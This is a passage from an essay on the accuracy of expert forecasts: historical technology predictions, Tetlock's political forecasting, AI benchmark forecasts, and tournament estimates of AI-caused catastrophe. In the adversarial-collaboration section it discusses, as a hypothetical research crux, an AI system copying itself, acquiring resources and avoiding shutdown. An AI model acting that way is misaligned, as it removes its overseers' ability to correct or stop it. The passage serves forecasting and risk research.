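Whether a forecast counts as accurate can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose someone predicted in 1970 that armies would have robot scouts in 2000, and an army demonstrated a working one in 1985. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the technology existed by the target date. Under the 30% rule it would be a failure because 1985 falls outside the permitted period of 1991 to 2009.

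The 30% rule can also count nearly correct forecasts as failures. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but Mullins marked the forecast as a failure because the figure had reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early for the rule. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned Mullins's study but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

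When a forecast is worded vaguely, its score depends a lot on the grader's judgement. One RAND forecast was that a central data store "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true in that period depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Albright's judges differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had happened. Kott and Perconti used a fairly lenient standard, counting a technology if any developed country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or a system in experimental use.

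Graders also leave out forecasts they cannot score. Mullins found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could verify only 57% of them. Kott and Perconti excluded vague statements and everything about nuclear, chemical and biological warfare. Their 76% accuracy figure is therefore not direct evidence of how well experts forecast the military technologies most likely to cause a global catastrophe.

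A success rate does not show how difficult the forecasts were, even if every forecast is graded correctly. Someone who predicts that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years will almost certainly be right. A fair test would compare the experts with a simple alternative, such as extending past trends or polling educated non-experts at the time, but such comparisons are rare. Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

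Warnings raise a further problem, because a good one may prevent the event it predicts. Gordon and Helmer worked out how a forecaster could allow for this. If f(x) is the probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is x, a consistent forecast satisfies:

f(x) = x

Suppose the risk of a war starts at 30%, and every 10 percentage points of announced risk prompt governments to reduce the real risk by 5 points. If x is the announced risk, the real risk is f(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x, and the only forecast that stays correct after governments respond to it is 20%. If the warning prevented the war, a grader might still count it as a false alarm. It is even harder to measure whether a forecast leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, but that is a better test than accuracy, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive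 Technologies* (2010).

### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by deciding how to score forecasts before anyone made them. In the study behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts gave probabilities for political and economic outcomes in about 60 countries, up to 25 years ahead. A typical question was whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of government spending. The options covered every possibility, so Tetlock could compare the experts with a baseline that gave each option an equal probability, which he called a "dart-throwing chimp".

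The experts answered questions about countries they specialised in and countries they did not. Open Philanthropy reports scores for short-range forecasts (one or two years) and longer-range forecasts (mostly three to five years). The table converts these scores into approximate percentages.

| Forecasts | Gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
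|---|---|---|
| Specialists, short-range | 15 points | 16% |
| Specialists, longer-range | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-specialists, short-range | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-specialists, longer-range | 14 points | 13% |

Specialist knowledge made short-range forecasts of which outcomes would happen slightly more accurate, but did not improve longer-range ones. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but these scores fall only modestly. They also cover very few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones, because the outcomes of most of those were not yet known.

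Tetlock and three colleagues returned to the longer forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). They examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would have nuclear weapons and where national borders would lie, both of which rarely change. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes, where specialists had no short-range advantage. Long-range skill therefore seems to depend heavily on the subject. A nuclear programme gives specialists more evidence to work with, since it takes years to build and needs unusual materials.

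The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later tournament, covered much shorter periods. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely of two outcomes. Superforecasters were clearly better than chance, and about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. These results are encouraging for forecasts a year ahead, but they cannot show how quickly superforecasters' accuracy would decline over 10 or 20 years.

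### The questions nobody asked

None of the retrospective studies measured what share of important developments the forecasters predicted. If a panel lists ten future developments and eight of them happen, its success rate is 80%. But if 40 equally important developments happened in the same period, including those eight, the panel foresaw only 20% of them. Kott and Perconti considered failing to predict an important technology just as serious as making a false prediction, but left the subject to future research.

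The accuracy of expert forecasts is hard to measure because someone has to decide, with hindsight, which developments a panel should have foreseen. But the published lists from the 1964 RAND study have some striking gaps. None of the 32 future weapons involves attacking an enemy's computers, and personal computers do not appear among the 31 scientific breakthroughs or the 25 developments in automation.

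Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that they could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs. They tried to work around this limit by asking the science panel for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, reasoning that need drives invention. This is a reasonable way to identify technologies people want, but a poor way to foresee accidents, side effects and other unwanted outcomes.

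A panel can also foresee a technology without considering its main danger. The RAND automation panel's final median forecast for a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test was 1990. The panel then assessed ten responses to automation, including retraining, a shorter working week and earlier retirement. All ten dealt with unemployment rather than with keeping such a machine under control.

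The weapons panel proposed 58 developments but dropped 26 because most members thought they were infeasible or ineffective. Gordon and Helmer accepted that relying on medians was unfair to members with unusual views, who might turn out to be right. They thought they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

Other omissions come from assumptions so basic that nobody thinks to question them. Several forecasts that Mullins checked were about countries that no longer existed by the target date, such as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The forecasters had considered how these countries would change but had assumed they would survive.

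More recent systems have had similar problems. Delta Scan, a British government project, drew on more than 250 experts to look up to 50 years ahead. The National Research Council found that it mostly covered well-understood technologies and paid too little attention to indirect effects and to unlikely but important events. TechCast, an online forecasting service launched in 1998, asks about 100 experts to estimate when people will adopt each technology. Its administrators choose the technologies, so it has no forecasts for any they overlook.

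## How well have experts foreseen AI progress?

Many AI forecasts give exact figures or probabilities for dates only a year or two away, so researchers can grade them more reliably than older technology forecasts. Since 2021, experts and superforecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on difficult tests. Some of their forecasts of AI's effects on business and public opinion have been too high, and others too low.

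### Early forecasts, 2016 to 2022

Researchers usually measure AI progress with *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems on which they compare systems. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores on two benchmarks in June 2022. The first, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and the second, MATH, has problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the top MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. They expected about 13% on MATH and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best system scored 50%.

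Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Steinhardt's mid-2022 forecasts for July 2023 were much more accurate. The results fell at the 41st percentile of the predicted distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both fairly close to the middle.

AI Impacts asked researchers about more practical milestones, such as folding laundry and writing school essays. Alexander compared the 2016 answers with what had happened and judged the overall pace they predicted "just right". Progress was slower than expected in games and robotics but faster in language and programming, so the errors partly cancelled out. The 2022 forecasts were less accurate. Respondents thought AI would need years to write a high-school history essay or to answer factual questions better than an expert, but within months ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both.

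### The tournament's first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group of forecasters gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
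| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score would be 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. But the four mistakes are not really separate, because improvements in the same kind of AI system produced all four results, and a forecaster who misjudged that trend would have missed every question.

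By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about these climate technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Excluding the public, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance.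 Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants still failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Both did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile of participants. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

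The correlations between participants' early accuracy and their long-range estimates of catastrophic risk were all close to zero, so early accuracy did not help identify whose estimates to trust. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

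Discussion may have made another 2030 forecast worse. In their final forecasts, both groups predicted that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. A reader commenting on the Planned Obsolescence article found that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after the discussion. Planned Obsolescence itself predicted that a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

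### A survey about 2025

The website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would develop during 2025, and 421 took part. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. Most participants came through social media and the website's newsletter. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than most AI researchers did.

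| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
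| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI's model autonomy risk level rises | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level rises | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion risk level rises | Medium | 40% likely | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
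| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but some participants answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement was lower than the score o3 had already reached by the end of 2024. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher figures. Without the o3 result, the survey would probably have produced another large underestimate.

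Of all the benchmarks, participants' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some relied on a general sense that the test was hard instead of extending the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a system good at cybersecurity competitions might also be good at cyberattacks.

The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting point. It listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated number explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which few people expected.

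Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Some people in the second group may expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubt that benchmark scores measure progress towards human-level AI.

### Forecasts overtaken within months

Few of the questions put to LEAP, the monthly expert panel, have reached their deadlines, but AI systems have already passed several of the predicted levels. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts expected 90% or more. Todd (2026) reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the top score had reached 94% by September 2026.

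The benchmark had changed by then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, says the corrections raised scores across the board. Some of the rise to 94% may therefore come from better answer keys. But the forecasts were too low even on the original version. The public had predicted 27% for the end of 2025 and 38% for 2027, but the score was about 41% by the end of 2025. The next year GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

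Scores on a programming benchmark overtook forecasts even faster. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A comment under that article points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and each previous top-scoring model had solved one. A system that could solve 14% of such problems would get at least five of 15 right about 5% of the time by luck. The forecast was probably too low, but a few lucky solutions could make it look wrong by several years.

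The research organisation METR uses a different measure, the *time horizon*. This is how long a human would need to do the longest software tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours, when the survey began on 20 April, to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public predicted 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the other two.

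Forecasts of company revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the total had already reached $100 billion by July.

### Who came closest?

Todd's October 2026 review compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if leaders said something would happen in six months, a good forecast was six to 18 months.

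This ranking is one informed person's reading of the evidence. Todd was a member of the LEAP panel, chose which forecasts to score and did not apply a common scoring rule to all the groups. The conclusion also supports a view Todd already held, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the review includes Todd's own forecasts, even unflattering ones. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 was higher than most panel members' forecasts but still far too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

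The claim about company leaders is the hardest to check, because they often make predictions in interviews, without probabilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and one of those had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then. The sample is very small, and an unnamed editor chose the predictions. The results are also compatible with Todd's view, because pass-or-fail grading does not distinguish a prediction that comes true six months late from one that never comes true.

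### A mathematical problem expected to last until 2054

The largest known error, measured in years, concerns mathematics. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a fourth survey in 2024, which asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, a set of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November.

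A median of 2054 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier solution, so an early result does not by itself prove that the forecast was unreasonable. But if a forecaster spread that 50% evenly over the 30 years to 2054, the first two years would get only about 3%.

LEAP's experts came closer. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. Their question was easier to satisfy, because substantial help was enough. Todd gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

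### Why were the forecasts too low?

Superforecasters usually start with a base rate and expect slow change, which works well for most political questions. This habit would explain why, in the 2022 tournament, they gave lower probabilities than the experts to all four AI results but forecast climate technology more accurately. The experts' probabilities for the AI results were also too low, which this habit cannot explain. Superforecasters have since changed their conclusions about AI, and perhaps their approach. In spring 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

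Todd blames some of the errors on misreading how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Scores can't double past 100%, so the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, measure progress better over the whole range. If that ratio doubles at regular intervals, a score of 2% rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. Someone who saw only the first two steps might expect slow progress for years.

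FrontierMath offers a rough test of how well AI progress can be forecast. The top score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, and a forecaster could have extended that trend in two ways.

| Method | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain in percentage points each month | 37% | 55% |
| Same gain in log odds each month | 54% | 93% |
| Actual score | 41% | 94% |

The log-odds method was much better for 2026 but worse for 2025. The comparison uses hindsight and only two starting points, and the benchmark's correction makes the last figure less certain. Still, the comparison shows that misreading the curve is only part of the explanation. LEAP's members saw a top score of 19% when they made their forecasts, and even a straight line from there would have passed 40% by the end of 2026. Todd's 32% was below that, so Todd must have expected progress to slow.

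Many LEAP members said directly that they expected limited progress. One wrote that the fastest progress was over and that scores would soon level off. A mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, and others thought AI companies had little commercial reason to work on it.

Another explanation is that forecasters averaged an old, slow trend with a new, fast one. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the two trends. The time-horizon forecasts fit this pattern. The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. For Todd's forecast of six hours, it would have to double about every four months, and in October that forecast looked on track.

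Averaging the fast and slow trends was reasonable if both seemed equally likely to continue, because a forecast halfway between them limits the size of the error. But if the fast trend continues, that forecast will be too low on every benchmark. A long list of underestimates may therefore come from one mistaken judgement about the pace of progress.

A forecaster who is unsure which trend will continue should give a wide range, but the public's ranges were too narrow. For FrontierMath, the public's typical 75th percentile forecast, the score they thought had only a 25% chance of being exceeded, was 35% for 2025, 50% for 2027 and 65% for 2030. The actual score had passed all three by September 2026.

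The choice of questions also makes forecasters look worse than they are. People write questions about benchmarks whose scores seem likely to change, and researchers notice when a score passes a forecast years early. If a score exceeds a 2030 forecast in 2026, the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until 2030. Any review of unresolved questions will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters make both equally often.

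The tournament and the AI Digest survey largely avoid this selection problem because their organisers fixed the questions in advance and graded the answers at set dates. The tournament's participants still greatly underestimated AI progress. The AI Digest's participants clearly underestimated progress on two of the five benchmarks, overestimated it on one and were almost exactly right on the other two. Selection probably exaggerates the general error but does not account for all of it.

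### From test scores to effects on society

A benchmark measures what an AI system can do under fixed conditions. RE-Bench tasks, for example, have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A system can therefore beat human experts on the benchmark without being able to take over their jobs. The system's effects also depend on prices, laws, habits and whether anyone chooses to use it.

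Forecasts of AI's economic and social effects have had mixed results. Todd reports that most forecasters correctly expected little visible change in total employment or economic output by late 2026. They expected about 4% of work to involve AI assistance by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The AI Digest's participants expected public concern about technology to rise about fivefold, but it rose by only about half. They also underestimated revenue by almost half, so optimism about AI did not push all their forecasts in one direction.

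One reason may be a lack of data. Forecasters can extend a long series of benchmark scores, but they have far fewer regular measurements of how AI affects work, crime or public opinion. Institutions can also change a measure halfway through, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the forecasts about persuasion will never be scored.

Self-driving taxis will be a useful test. LEAP's median expert expected them to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, up from an estimated 0.27% at the end of 2024. Superforecasters expected 2% and 8%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster explains his forecast of 2.2% for 2027. Another panel member extrapolated the growth of Waymo's taxi fleet and got 1.4% by January 2028 and 18% by 2031, before allowing for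 competition from Tesla. Even rapid exponential growth can leave the share small for several years, so the experts could be too optimistic about 2027 and still be nearly right about 2030.

Employment forecasts also cannot be checked yet. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier growth continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of more than 4%.

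LEAP has also asked twice how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small for a period in which AI reached several forecast milestones years early. The panel may believe that test scores are a poor guide to social effects, or it may be adjusting too slowly again.

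## How far can expert estimates of catastrophe be trusted?

Domain experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought human extinction this century was six times as likely as the superforecasters did. Neither group can show that it is right, and their estimates barely converged after months of paid debate. The available checks are indirect. In the most relevant one, on AI and biology, experts' estimates were too high on some questions and too low on others.

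### The tournament's estimates

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the medians published by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
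| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The groups' estimates differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

The disagreement about AI is partly about timing. The experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%). The ratio fell to 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100. The 2030 figures are the least reliable, because people's answers about tiny probabilities are so unstable, but the ratio also fell between 2050 and 2100.

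The AI medians are also less reliable than they look, because only about 30 AI experts answered those questions. The five who best predicted other participants' views gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the superforecasters' median. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters beat experts at predicting participants' views only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another at length, so this advantage may come more from familiarity with each other's thinking than from insight.

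### Why argument changed so few minds

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and all know one another's current estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the condition about starting assumptions is particularly doubtful in practice. Karger and colleagues also doubt that the tournament's participants were perfectly rational. But even careful, open-minded people could still have disagreed widely after four months if they began with different views of how the world works.

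There is good evidence that people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it start from different assumptions. Sceptics tend to assume that the world changes slowly, so they think the rapid extinction of a species of eight billion is very unlikely. People who are worried often start from the history of other animals. On most continents, many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and they expect something similar to happen to humans once AI is far more capable than people.

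Experts who disagree about the risk from advanced AI take their base rates from different reference classes. One side compares it with earlier technologies, which humanity has survived, and the other with the arrival of a more intelligent species. No amount of data about AI will show which class it belongs in.

The way superforecasters are chosen may reinforce their assumption that little will change. On most tournament questions little changes before the deadline, so people who expect little change score well and are more likely to become superforecasters. This is a good way to find people who don't overreact to the news, but it is less clear that they can also recognise the rare case in which everything changes.

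Doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was then 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. In the tournament itself, their medians for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225% and 2%. When asked about extinction by 2200 under the new assumption, the groups were closer, at 3% and 7%. These comparisons are rough because only 23 experts answered, and the later question covered extinction from any cause.

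The teams also disagreed in their written reasons. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways and might need to succeed only once.

Selection could also have raised the experts' estimates. People who think AI could end humanity are more likely to study the subject than people who find the idea silly. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement treat extinction risk as a priority. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

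But community opinion can't be the whole explanation. The experts put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, over seven times the superforecasters' figure. The philosopher Toby Ord, a prominent effective altruist, had estimated only 0.1% for a broader set of nuclear disasters over a slightly longer period.

People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A pessimistic temperament would produce this pattern, but so would a well-founded belief that societies cope badly with shocks. If worried people are more likely to become experts on these risks, that is a reason to distrust the experts' average as a summary of informed opinion, but it does not show that their arguments are wrong.

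### The search for a question that would settle it

The writer Scott Alexander offered another explanation for the deadlock. Many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and they may not have had enough time to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

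Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics took part in an eight-week project in April and May 2023. All the worried participants were domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

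Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These changes were small and had little to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

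Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which counts against Alexander's explanation. However, the organisers had chosen the participants for their strong disagreement, so the sample was not random.

The main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. If there were no such finding, the worried group would be reassured, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from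 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

There is a mathematical reason to expect small numbers here. Suppose both sides think an event has a 50% chance of happening. A worried person at 25% would move to 30% if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, while a sceptic at 1% would move to 1.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them is 24 points now and would become 28.5 or 19.5, which average 24. This is because a consistent forecaster's possible updated beliefs must average out to their current one. If one side stays above the other whatever happens, the expected gap can shrink only when they disagree about how likely the event is.

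Experts and superforecasters in the tournament made similar forecasts of many near-term AI developments but disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. In the collaboration, the worried group would learn most from progress in making AI systems follow human intentions, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or AI systems that visibly sought power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, would do little to change either group's view.

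The groups were much closer on long-range questions. The worried group gave a median probability of 88% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. The worried group saw a 40% chance of at least one severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, which fits the shrinking of the tournament's ratios over time.

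Researchers often still disagree after an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had worked with scientific opponents. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of them had been able to run studies together, but experts who disagree about the risk of human extinction cannot test it by experiment.

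Combining the two sides' estimates doesn't produce a trustworthy compromise, because the result depends on how they are averaged. The mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that expert groups diverge so much that researchers have no firm human baseline against which to compare other methods.

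The dispute matters less for some decisions than readers might expect from the numbers. When the tournament's organisers asked both groups how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential catastrophe, or how to assign 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A government could rely on either group when deciding whether to fund some research on AI safety, but it would need to know which was right when deciding whether to halt a profitable technology.

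### Does short-range accuracy show whom to believe?

The people who did best on the tournament's early questions did not share a view about the long-range risks, although the organisers had hoped they would. The Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations between accuracy on those questions and estimates of the risks, and none was statistically significant.

These results do not support the popular arguments that the most accurate forecasters think the danger is small, or that they think it is large. Nor do they show that skill at short-range forecasting is unrelated to skill at long-range forecasting. The institute measured whether accurate forecasters' opinions about 2100 differ from those of less accurate forecasters, not whether those opinions are correct.

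A real link could also be hard to detect with so few questions. Luck affects every forecaster's score, and it weakens any correlation according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

Suppose the true correlation between skill and low estimates of risk is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15, just short of statistical significance in a sample of 150 people.

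The overall comparison also hides differences between subjects, because the experts' better forecasts on AI and worse forecasts on climate technology roughly cancelled out. The experts were also more worried about AI, so their better forecasts on it are a modest reason to take their concern more seriously. But all four AI results reflected a single trend, and someone could have predicted the test scores perfectly and still think extinction very unlikely.

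The results due in 2030 will cover eight years instead of two or three, but even a 25-year record may not settle who forecast better, because the result could depend on one event. Tetlock and three colleagues rescored their forecasts from 1988 and 1997 under imagined histories. The specialists' advantage in predicting the spread of nuclear weapons would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

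Some researchers think a single probability is the wrong way to express this much ignorance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a six-sided die on which one side is known to have a star and three others might. The *belief* that a star will come up is 1/6, counting only the known star, and its *plausibility* is 4/6, counting the possible ones too. An expert on AI could use two such numbers to separate evidence that points towards catastrophe from evidence that merely fails to rule it out. They would not make the underlying judgements more accurate, and a government given a range from nearly zero to 20% would still have to decide what to do.

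### What biologists expected from AI

The link between AI and epidemics is easier to test because researchers can measure some of the steps that would precede a disaster, though they can't check the final one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where experts can consult decades of records of real attacks.

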